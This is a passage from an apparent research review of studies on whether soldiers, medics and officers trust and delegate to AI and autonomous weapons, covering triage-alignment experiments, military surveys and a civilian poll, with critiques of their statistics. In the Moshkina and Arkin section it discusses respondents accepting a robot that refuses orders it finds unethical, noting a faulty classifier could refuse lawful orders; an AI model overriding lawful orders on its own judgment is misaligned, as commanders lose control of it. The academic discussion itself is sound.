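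McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. Each participant took the attribute assessment, then saw decisions made by a closely aligned machine, a badly misaligned one and a baseline, and said how much they trusted each. The alignment score compared the participant's decisions with the machine's.

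Alignment predicted trust only weakly, accounting for about 5% of the variation. The correlation was 0.22 when the machines differed on one attribute (63 people, 189 ratings) and 0.23 when they differed on several (64 people, 256 ratings).

The result for delegation looks much stronger. When the medics had to choose between a machine aligned on several attributes and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, compared with the 50% that indifference would have produced. According to Kitware, the program's second phase aimed to raise this preference from 60% to 85%, so their choices met the target.

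A weak effect on trust and a strong one on delegation can both be real, because a forced choice counts slight and strong preferences equally. A medic who finds the aligned machine marginally less bad than the baseline is counted the same as one who is enthusiastic about it. In the field, the medic could also decide in person, an option this comparison leaves out. McVay and colleagues give no result for the human professional either, so it remains unclear whether medics would prefer an aligned machine to a colleague. The 85% figure measures only preference, and McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, call it essential to find out whether aligned systems are actually better as well as more trusted.

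Another limit, which matters more for robots with coded rules, is that the medics did not have a list of the machine's rules. They had to work out its priorities from a series of decisions. The experiment therefore tested whether people delegate to a machine that behaves like them, not whether they delegate to one whose principles they know.

The program's main journal article is *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), by Amy Summerville and colleagues. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarize it as finding that both online volunteers and military triage experts were more willing to trust and delegate to machines that they perceived as deciding the way they would. Perceived similarity is weaker evidence than a measured score, because people who already trust a machine may also be quicker to see it as similar to themselves.

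### A test with civilians

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study for the same program with 263 people who had no medical training, most of them recruited on Reddit. Participants made four triage choices. They then read similar scenarios in which a simulated decision-maker made either the same kind of choice as they had or the opposite one, and rated how much they trusted it. Roughly a third of the participants saw an explanation for each choice, a third could open one by pressing a button, and the rest got none.

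Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. With no explanation, the odds were 0.64 times those with the button, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). The trust survey also included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own, so part of the link between agreement and "trust" may only show that people noticed the agreement.

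Smith and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that explanations help most when people already agree with the machine. If anything, their estimates point the other way. Having no explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 among participants who disagreed with the machine and by about 0.90 (0.64 × 1.41) among those who agreed, so it made less difference to those who agreed. But neither of the relevant interaction terms is close to statistical significance (*p* = 0.89 and 0.36), so the study supports no conclusion about who benefits most from explanations. The researchers also measured only trust and never asked anyone to delegate.

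### The British trial

British military medics took part in a related trial in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK defense ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, describes a joint effort with DARPA. The researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure each medic's merit focus, affiliation focus, and the weight they gave to the length and quality of a patient's remaining life. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would trust that "medic" enough to delegate.

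The researchers revealed that the medic was an AI only after the exercise. This separates the effect of shared priorities from that of attitudes to machines. But participants had no reason to think the medic was a machine when they decided whether to delegate to it, and they might have answered differently had they known. Dstl's March 2026 announcement gives neither the number of participants nor any results. Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating will let medics treat more people faster. To support that, the trial would have to show a benefit to patients as well as a preference among medics.

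### Shared priorities that the law forbids

Two of the attributes in these studies, affiliation focus and merit focus, are hard to reconcile with the legal rule that only medical grounds may decide who is treated first. A medic with a strong affiliation focus might delegate more readily to a machine with the same focus, and alignment would then increase delegation to a machine that breaks the law.

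The other two attributes leave more room for legitimate differences. Competent medics can disagree about how much danger to accept or when to stop treating one patient and look for others. A force could therefore let each medic adjust a machine's behavior on these points within limits, but it should fix the behavior on affiliation and merit for everyone.

Medics seem to accept some differences in values but not others when they delegate. Keswani and colleagues cite interviews and related work by Borders and others in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, provided the difference stayed within a professional range. Medics who ignored group membership in their own triage were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favored the in-group. An alignment score that measures only the size of a difference would not capture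 this. Two machines could be equally far from a medic's scores, one because it is a little more cautious and the other because it favors its own side, and the medic might accept only the first.

Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 Americans about which kind of AI they would prefer if all were equally accurate. For military targeting, a majority chose an AI that explains itself and reasons like "a thoughtful, informed person" rather than one whose reasoning is accurate but unfamiliar or one that cannot explain itself. The flattering description of the first AI probably made more people choose it. Because the survey compared AIs with each other, someone who opposed any use of AI in targeting could still have picked the human-like one.

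### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

Two people can make the same choice for different reasons, and most of the triage experiments could not separate agreement on the choice from agreement on the reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study of 121 people from the United States and Britain. They used a questionnaire to find out which values each participant ranked higher, such as caring for others or personal achievement. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors.

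For example, a person who values caring for others above achievement might have to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation. The first advisor recommends the party because it shows care for the friend, so both the decision and the reason match the person's values. The second also recommends the party, but because attending will strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommends staying home because caring for a friend over the long run means not exhausting oneself. Each advisor kept to its pattern throughout.

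Participants first said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar dilemma. They then considered new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment, screening job applicants or drafting a message to a friend, and could refuse all three advisors. The percentages for the advisors leave out the refusals:

| Choice | Refused all advisors | Decision and reasons match | Only decision matches | Only reasons match |
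|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask about a dilemma | Not an option | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Consult on a personal task | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Consult on a task affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Let it draft a message for review | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Let it act on a personal task | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Let it act on a task affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

When people wanted advice, they preferred the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative that starts from their own values. A simpler possibility is that the advisor with the "opposite" recommendation agreed with some participants. The researchers inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire, and someone who values friendship might still have planned to stay home and work.

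Participants no longer preferred an advisor that shared their reasons when the advisor was to act. Those who let an advisor act split almost evenly among the three, so neither kind of alignment made a visible difference. The AI's role mattered far more. Over the same six tasks, refusals rose from 12% when the AI would only advise to 38% when it would act. In an exploratory analysis, Park and colleagues also found that people with stronger values were more likely to refuse help with advice and drafting. If this holds for soldiers, the commanders who care most about a robot's principles may be among the hardest to persuade to delegate.

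Knowing a robot's programmed principles can resemble either kind of agreement, depending on how specific the principles are. If the patrol leader learns that the supply robot "gives priority to protecting civilians," the leader may share that value, and so agree with the robot on reasons alone, without knowing what it will do at the farmyard. Protecting civilians could be a reason to wait outside, or to hurry through so that the soldiers defending the farm get their ammunition. If the leader learns instead that the robot never enters a village the brigade has closed, the leader can also predict the decision, and may agree with both the rule and its result.

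The comparison is also limited because Park's advisors gave reasons that a language model had written to fit a chosen decision, whereas a coded constraint blocks the action it forbids. Knowing the constraint should therefore justify delegating better than reading an advisor's reasons does. This difference largely disappears when a robot runs on a language model that only describes its principles in words.

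The even split may also be partly due to the experiment's design. Participants never saw how the advisors would handle the new tasks, so they had to guess from earlier replies about different problems. An operator who has tested a robot on similar missions would know more about how it will behave.

### Moral advice from a robot colleague

An operator who makes the final decision may still let a machine influence it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied this with 62 US military cadets on a strategic studies course. For three months, each cadet worked in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant that gathered intelligence, validated targets and analyzed threats. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike head for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

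The cadets then faced an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from letting all the soldiers die to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to letting all the civilians die to save all the soldiers, with about 4 million. The options in between divided the deaths between the two groups. Each cadet chose first without advice, then again after the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which favors sacrificing the civilians. The cadet chose a third time after it recommended minimizing civilian deaths.

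| | Robot assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice after the first advice | 20 of 41 (49%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Of these, changed again after the second advice | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

On the five-point scale, the median choice moved one step toward sacrificing civilians after the first piece of advice and moved back after the second. Everyone who changed their choice after the second piece of advice moved toward protecting civilians. In the end, about two-thirds of the cadets held their original position, about a third protected civilians more than they had at first, and one protected them less.

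The robot seems to have influenced people about as much as the human did, but the groups were so small that the figures are also compatible with a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The two pieces of advice also always came in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so some of the return to protecting civilians may come from cadets reconsidering a choice that had made them uncomfortable. One cadet wrote that choosing to kill only civilians "would make me a monster."

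Cadets with the robot often questioned its right to give moral advice. They doubted that software could understand why killing civilians is wrong, even if it could count the dead. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Another considered it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. One cadet called the human assistant an idiot and another could not remember who he was, but none raised this doubt about him.

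These objections did not make the robot's group any more resistant to its advice. Cadets who changed their minds mostly cited the argument, for example that fewer people would die, and did not mention trusting the robot. People can deny a machine moral authority and still adopt its conclusion. This is a reason for commanders not to rely on operators' stated skepticism as a safeguard, especially since the first advice pushed cadets toward deliberately sacrificing civilians to save soldiers, which the principle of distinction does not permit.

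Tossell and colleagues recommend that a machine show competing values side by side and let the person reflect, instead of issuing one recommendation. Their experiment tested the robot's influence on the cadets, so it can't show whether they would have let the robot make the choice. The cadets were also told only what the robot recommended, not what rules, if any, it followed.

### A machine that soldiers ignored

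Advice can also have no detectable effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played a gunner controlling a remote weapon from a shelter 500 meters away and watched 12 short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. In one series the stranger might carry a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. The trainees could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed both the law of armed conflict and these rules of engagement.

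Some films had on-screen labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and these labels were sometimes wrong. The likelihood of a correct decision did not differ significantly between correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on what they saw for themselves, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. They also describe the right decision in their films as fairly obvious, but their published estimates suggest otherwise for one series. In the sharper films, averaging over the other conditions, the model implies that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he carried a camera, meaning that most would have shot him. Accurate labels could have improved these decisions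 considerably but apparently did not.

The West Point cadets, who did sometimes follow wrong advice, had only seconds to judge an aircraft, while the Australian trainees watched a person for about 20 seconds. People may let a machine influence them more when they feel unable to judge for themselves, which is also when they are least able to catch its errors.

Of these experiments, the Australian study is the most closely related to the law of armed conflict, because the researchers judged people's choices against that law. But every trainee worked under the same rules and pulled the trigger in person, with no opportunity to delegate. The researchers varied what the software appeared to detect, not what the trainees knew about the software's principles.

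### The missing direct test

None of the experiments described here varied what operators knew about a robot's rules on the law of armed conflict and then measured how much initiative they gave it. The triage studies come closest in measuring delegation, but their participants inferred a machine's priorities from its choices, and those priorities were personal ones that the law sometimes forbids.

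A direct test could give every operator the same robot with the same coded constraints and vary only what they know about it. Operators would be randomly assigned to groups. One group might be told only that the robot "complies with the law of war." A second would read the actual rules, and a third would read the rules and see test results showing when they fail. A fourth would read an equally long text about the robot's engine, to check whether any extra information makes people more comfortable. Each operator would then write an order for each of several missions, deciding which functions to leave to the robot, where, and what it may do if it loses its communications link.

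The missions would have to include some for which the robot's rules are adequate and some for which they aren't, such as a route past people lying in the dark, whom its camera often misses. Knowing the robot's rules would be useful if it led operators to grant more initiative on the first kind of mission and less on the second. If they granted more on both, they would trust the robot more without being better at judging when to trust it. The researchers would also need to ask whether each operator agrees with the rules, because someone who understands that a robot stops for every civilian may still limit its initiative if they think it is too cautious.

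Such a test would need more people than most of these studies had. If each operator made a single yes-or-no decision, detecting a rise in delegation from 40% to 50% would take about 385 people per group, at the usual standards of statistical power. Fewer would be needed if each operator made several decisions, but a study with 64 medics or 62 cadets divided among four groups could detect only a very large effect.

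## What soldiers and officers say they would delegate

Researchers have used questionnaires to study attitudes to armed robots for almost two decades, but they have hardly ever asked people what they would delegate. Some asked what is acceptable or appropriate, and others asked whether a soldier would deploy beside a robot or how much an officer trusts it. The same person can answer these questions differently about the same robot. A medic might find an evacuation robot acceptable, distrust it on rough ground and still send it because no helicopter can fly.

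### Three older studies

Moshkina and Arkin report one of the earliest surveys, which closed in October 2007, in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. The US Army funded the survey and also the ethical governor that Arkin was developing at the time. The 430 people who completed the online questionnaire answered questions about a human soldier, a robot that a soldier controls, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to use lethal force.

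Two questions bear directly on initiative. The first was whether robots should meet a higher ethical standard than soldiers, the same standard or a lower one. The second was whether a robot may refuse an unethical order from a human.

| Answer | Military experience (127) | Policymakers (69) | Roboticists (234) | Public (116) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher standard than a soldier | 58% | 62% | 67% | 70% |
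| Same standard | 39% | 37% | 32% | 28% |
| Lower standard | 3% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Robot may refuse: agree | 60% | 49% | 56% | 66% |
| Robot may refuse: disagree | 27% | 36% | 26% | 22% |

Moshkina and Arkin infer that people care more about a robot behaving ethically than about it staying under human control, but the answers don't quite show this. Their paper describes the question in one place as about "an unethical order" and in another as about an order the robot "finds unethical." A soldier could easily accept a robot refusing the first kind of order but not the second, because a robot with a faulty classifier might refuse a lawful order.

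Other questions, quoted in a companion paper by Moshkina and Arkin, asked whether it is acceptable for a soldier, and then for each kind of robot, to kill "in a manner consistent with the existing laws of war". Averaged over four situations, 79% of those with military experience accepted this from a soldier, 70% from a controlled robot and 44% from an autonomous one. Acceptance was 35 percentage points lower for the autonomous robot than for the soldier, even though respondents were told that both obeyed the law. Nobody was asked the question without that assurance, so the survey can't show whether it raised acceptance.

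The public's figures were lower (64%, 49% and 25%), but they fell 39 points from soldier to autonomous robot, much like the military's. People with military experience were more willing than civilians to accept lawful killing in general, but nearly as reluctant to have a machine do it instead of a person.

Acceptance also depended heavily on the robot's job. Across all groups, 85% accepted an autonomous robot for reconnaissance and 73% for sentry duty, but only 40% for direct combat and 30% for crowd control.

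The sample was poor. Moshkina and Arkin advertised in magazines and newsgroups and at Arkin's own talks, so the volunteers were people interested in the subject, and 89% of them were men. About 27% of the roboticists, or some 63 people, also had military experience, so roughly half of the "military" group were robotics researchers, who are not typical soldiers.

Galliott and Wyatt had a better military sample for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). In early 2019 they surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They asked how willing the trainees were to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission," and described four levels of robot independence.

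If a human operator controlled every function, 3% of the cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. This rose to 6% if the robot performed some preprogrammed functions by itself. If the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in a set area, only 52% were willing or somewhat willing. At the fourth level, a fully autonomous weapon, 42% of navy, 48% of army and 50% of air force cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.

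Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" of cadets would refuse to deploy beside a fully autonomous weapon, but their own figures put the share at about 47% across the three services. They may have counted cadets who were unsure, as they do in a note on the third level, where they include the unsure among those who "expressed discomfort."

Cadets may be unwilling to deploy beside a robot because they fear it will shoot the wrong people, themselves included, or because they think a commander should never delegate the decision to shoot to a machine. The cadets' concerns fit the first explanation somewhat better, since 86% rated targeting accuracy as an important risk and 83% safety, compared with 59% for accountability.

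Fewer than 12% of respondents thought it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to enemy combatants, while at least 83% thought it important that they might reduce harm to civilians, allies and their own forces. Galliott and Wyatt call this a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. However, the question did not distinguish enemies who are still fighting from those who have surrendered or been wounded, whom the law of armed conflict protects. Cadets who gave the low rating may have been thinking only of enemies who were still fighting.

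The third study, *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), used interviews with 17 serving Australian Army officers, ranging from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. The group is too small for meaningful percentages, but interviews suit the subject, which is how an army's shared beliefs influence its use of new machines in command and control. Neads and colleagues give the example of the French army in 1940. It had tanks as good as Germany's or better, but its officers dismissed armored maneuver because they doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out offensive operations. An army could similarly buy robots that can plan their own routes, yet let operators steer them by hand for years.

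These studies are dated, because the participants had not seen ground robots carry supplies and casualties in Ukraine, or software that accepts orders in plain language. Pekarev (2024), in *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems*, gives a similar warning about interviews with Estonian military experts on ground robots. The interviews date from 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion made drones a familiar part of conventional war.

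### How a conjoint experiment works

If researchers ask officers whether they trust autonomous weapons, each officer will imagine a different weapon. A *conjoint experiment* avoids this by describing a complete system and varying its features at random.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used this method in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train the people from whom the services choose their generals and admirals. Each description covered nine attributes. The two systems below are invented combinations of levels that appeared in the survey:

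| Attribute | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground | Air |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection | Strike |
| Precision | Maximum | Moderate |
| Autonomy | Mixed human and machine control | Full |
| Civilian deaths | 0–2 | 200–220 |
| Soldiers saved | 20–22 | 200–220 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium | High |
| Regulation | International | None |
| Other country using it | France | China |

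Each officer rated nine systems, one at a time, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

A computer assigned the level of every attribute at random, so the fully autonomous systems were, on average, as precise, deadly and well regulated as those under mixed control. Any difference between their average ratings should therefore come from autonomy. Trust averaged 0.68 for systems under mixed control and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, so full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09. The same calculation works for each attribute, so one short survey can measure all nine effects.

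Random combinations can be strange, such as a communications relay that kills hundreds of civilians. Lushenko argues that these resemble the uncertainty of real planning, but officers who found a description absurd may have rated it carelessly. However, when officers saw one scenario both before and after the main task, their answers matched 87% of the time.

### What the war-college officers trusted

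Lushenko describes nearly 100 usable responses, and more than 800 ratings, in an account for the Modern War Institute at West Point. These are the main effects:

| Change in the system | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Effect on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Regulation: from none to international | +0.09 | +0.36 |
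| Autonomy: from mixed control to full | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Purpose: from strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +0.05 | +0.20 |

These are changes in an average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. Most are less than half a point on a five-point scale. The platform and the other countries using the system made no clear difference, even when those countries included China or Russia.

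Civilian harm mattered far more than any other factor. Only the highest death toll brought the average below the midpoint of the scale, to 0.47. Even fully autonomous systems averaged above the midpoint, so the officers were less skeptical overall than Lushenko's discussion suggests.

In their comments, several officers weighed civilian deaths against soldiers' lives. One distrusted any system that could kill one or two thousand civilians to save two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if it "saves at least as many US soldiers." The proportionality rule sets no such ratio, so a robot programmed to follow this one could break the law and still have the officer's trust.

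Lethality had a smaller effect by itself, but it increased the effect of autonomy. Officers trusted systems that collected intelligence more than systems that carried out strikes, and combining strikes with full autonomy reduced trust by a further 0.12. They also trusted manually operated systems less than those under mixed control. Most seem to have wanted the machine to do part of the work and a person to keep some control.

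The regulation result comes closest to showing whether a legal assurance makes officers trust a machine. International regulation raised trust by about a third of a step compared with no regulation. US regulation did almost as well, averaging 0.66 against 0.67, so the officers may have cared more that rules existed than who wrote them. In the Modern War Institute account, Lushenko goes further and describes officers as trusting machines whose use aligns with international law. But the officers knew only what kind of regulation applied, not what the rules required or whether the machine followed them, so they were responding to a label. The result also doesn't show whether the officers gave the extra trust to systems that deserved it.

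Trusting a system differs from approving its use, and Lushenko asked only about trust. The survey therefore can't measure how often the two differ, although some comments suggest that they do. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that it was a big part of the future. An officer who thinks this way may approve the purchase of a robot and then forbid it to leave the track. Lushenko also points out that politicians and senior commanders may direct officers to adopt AI, in which case the officers' approval is little evidence of their trust. Conversely, an officer may trust a weapon to hit its target but reject it because the rules of engagement may change faster than its software.

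### The battlefield and the war room

Lushenko has published two interpretations of these results. The Modern War Institute account is about trust in machines on the battlefield, while the 2026 article is about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. The month, colleges, nine attributes and several of the officers' comments are the same in both, so they almost certainly describe one survey.

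The safer interpretation is that the results apply to weapons and other equipment in the field. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary," and then learned its platform, its precision and the deaths it caused. The description did not mention a program that advises a president or a headquarters on strategy. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar considerations at every level of war, and suggests that scholars who disagree could write scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, any conclusion about strategy depends on Lushenko's argument.

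In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains US officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This result is uncomfortable because inaccurate systems misidentify targets, and the cadets will soon supervise robots directly.

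In separate work, Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow found that cadets prefer directing machines to being directed by them. Lushenko cites this as evidence that service members distinguish AI on the battlefield from AI in the war room and do not want to hand decisions over completely. A robot with a lot of initiative could still satisfy the cadets' preference if a soldier sets its mission and limits, but a planning program that tells a platoon where to go would not, even if it was unarmed and could not act itself.

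### Soldiers who had handled the machines

Few of the people in these surveys had worked with the systems they judged. The US Army's armaments center has tried to correct this by measuring soldiers' trust during exercises. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 114 soldiers at six events: a tabletop war game (13 soldiers), a drone demonstration (10), a virtual environment (26), force-on-force exercises with simulated munitions (18), an engineering trial (23) and live-fire tests (24). The machines included drones that drop munitions and armed four-legged robots.

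At several events, soldiers answered questions before training, after training and after using the machine. In the live-fire tests, three groups used drones that performed with varying success, which could show whether soldiers trust a drone more when it performs better. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and only four of six soldiers could complete a round of practice with the four-legged robot because it malfunctioned.

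Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote new questions because existing questionnaires, which mostly rely on civilians, omit topics such as covering fire and the risk of killing friendly troops. Soldiers compared the machine with a "battle buddy." Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, sorted the questions into four groups. Three concerned following the mission plan, being dangerous or negligent, and comparing well with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive statements about trust counted in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, and blamed some confusing questions. They have published no trust scores from the six events, so the work is more useful as a guide to method than as evidence of what soldiers think.

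*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, does report opinions, gathered in four questionnaires from December 2023 to September 2024. The largest had 140 respondents and the smallest 10. Most respondents were US soldiers, some surveyed just after exercises and others online.

Soldiers' and officers' views on autonomous weapons ranged from never using one to letting it identify, target and attack on its own. They were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and for detecting and identifying targets. They expected the weapons to make units more effective, but they did not regard them as teammates or substitutes for soldiers. Some said they would have to stay close to such a weapon and watch it more carefully. If so, a robot meant to free soldiers for other work would take up their time.

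The soldiers' standards varied with the question. In free-text answers, they wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% accuracy for friendly forces and civilians. When 22 soldiers specified how confident the AI would have to be before they acted on its output, their answers averaged between 70% and 80%. Accuracy and confidence are different quantities, and the second sample was very small, but a commander who set a robot's confidence threshold at 70% to 80% could get a weapon that falls short of the 90% accuracy soldiers wanted.

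One pilot questionnaire asked soldiers what level of confidence was required under two rules of engagement: "weapons tight," when soldiers may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons free," when they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. This is a promising way to test how rules affect delegation, but only 10 soldiers answered, and the article gives no separate results for the two conditions.

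The respondents were clearer about what they wanted to know before using an autonomous weapon. They asked how it tells friend from foe, how often it had succeeded and failed on similar missions, and what independent testers had found. Decision-makers also wanted to try it themselves in difficult conditions.

### The public in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides a much larger and more recent comparison with civilians. For the paper, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online between late January and early March 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), so 4 is the midpoint. The table gives the average ratings for four of the countries. Its last row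 shows average agreement, also from 1 to 7, with a general principle.

| Use of AI or principle | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
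| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
| Destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |
| *Principle:* machines should never decide over life and death without human control | 6.17 | 6.12 | 6.13 | 6.14 |

In all nine countries, people rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest, but its rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. Like the military, the public prefers nonlethal uses to lethal ones and is most wary when a machine uses lethal force without a person. The ratings can't be compared across studies because Jungherr and colleagues asked what is appropriate, Lushenko asked about trust, and Galliott and Wyatt asked about deploying beside a robot.

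The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Germans agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but gave a slightly favorable average rating to a system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. The wording may explain part of this, since the item described a *defense* system, and respondents may have pictured a gun shooting down missiles or assumed that whoever switched it on was in control. People also seem to hold the principle without applying it strictly to specific cases.

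The statistical analysis supports this explanation. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to how people rated the six uses as a whole. Even for the fully autonomous lethal system, the kind of system that principle is about, ratings were more strongly associated with the belief that AI benefits society (a standardized association of 0.74) than with principled opposition (−0.17). People with more confidence in international rules and institutions were also somewhat more favorable to military AI, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

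Many people had no settled view. In France, only 567 of the 1,000 respondents rated all six uses, and the researchers estimated the missing answers for their main analysis. The survey did not include Ukraine, where civilians have had the most exposure to these machines.

### From answers to actions

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers in the survey only rated descriptions, without deciding whether to use anything, and nobody's safety depended on their ratings. The other surveys have the same limitation, and none tracked what respondents later allowed a robot to do.

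Experiments that recorded behavior give reasons to be cautious about survey answers. Many of the operators in Chiou's experiment said they generally trusted the software, yet they kept overriding it. US cadets questioned a robot's moral judgment but were no more resistant to its advice than to a person's. In DARPA's triage research, shared values were only weakly related to medics' trust but strongly related to their choice of whom to delegate to. The West Point experiment on automation bias also measured behavior, but only whether participants accepted advice. None of these studies compared what people said they would delegate with what they later delegated, so they show that attitudes and actions can differ but not how misleading surveys are.

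Stated opinions can also change before anyone acts on them. In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2022) gave 14 experts, three of them military, a scenario in which an armed aircraft detects people aiming weapons at soldiers it is protecting while they clear bombs from a road. The aircraft could warn the soldiers, ask permission to attack or attack by itself. In some versions, it had also identified the people by their faces with 99% confidence. The experts ranked the options, discussed the values at stake and then ranked the options again. Verdiesen and Dignum report that the discussion changed how acceptable the options seemed. However, the study had only 12 usable responses. It also had no group that ranked the options twice without a discussion, so some of the change may have come from ranking them a second time.

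Adding a few words to a survey question can have a similar effect. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in which Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the question said the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. Soldiers in the field usually know or soon learn whether a robot has such advantages, but a survey may not mention them.

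Soldiers could delegate less or more than they predict. Galliott and Wyatt expect a unit that distrusts a robot to ignore it or leave it behind, whatever doctrine requires, and Lushenko warns that skeptical soldiers may intervene so often that the robot is of little use. But a soldier who told a researcher that a robot must never choose its own route might let it do so when the alternative is carrying a stretcher across open ground under fire. A commander may also choose the mode in which a soldier has to use a robot.

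Records of what forces do in war also don't settle whether soldiers are willing to delegate. Operators in Ukraine usually drive their ground robots manually, but many of those robots may be unable to navigate by themselves. To learn about willingness, researchers need to study soldiers who can choose between manual and autonomous modes.

The US Army's virtual environment may come closest to showing whether soldiers delegate what they say they would. In it, 26 soldiers operated a lethal drone and an armed four-legged robot, and the researchers recorded how much they relied on the machines and how they answered the trust questionnaire. Mezzacappa and colleagues now want future questions to follow hands-on use of a specific weapon, so that soldiers speculate less. Asking the soldiers beforehand would also help. They could specify which functions they would leave to the robot, on which missions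 and with what limits, and the simulator could log the modes they then chose. The researchers could then check whether the soldiers who had ruled out letting a robot pick its route were the ones who steered it by hand.
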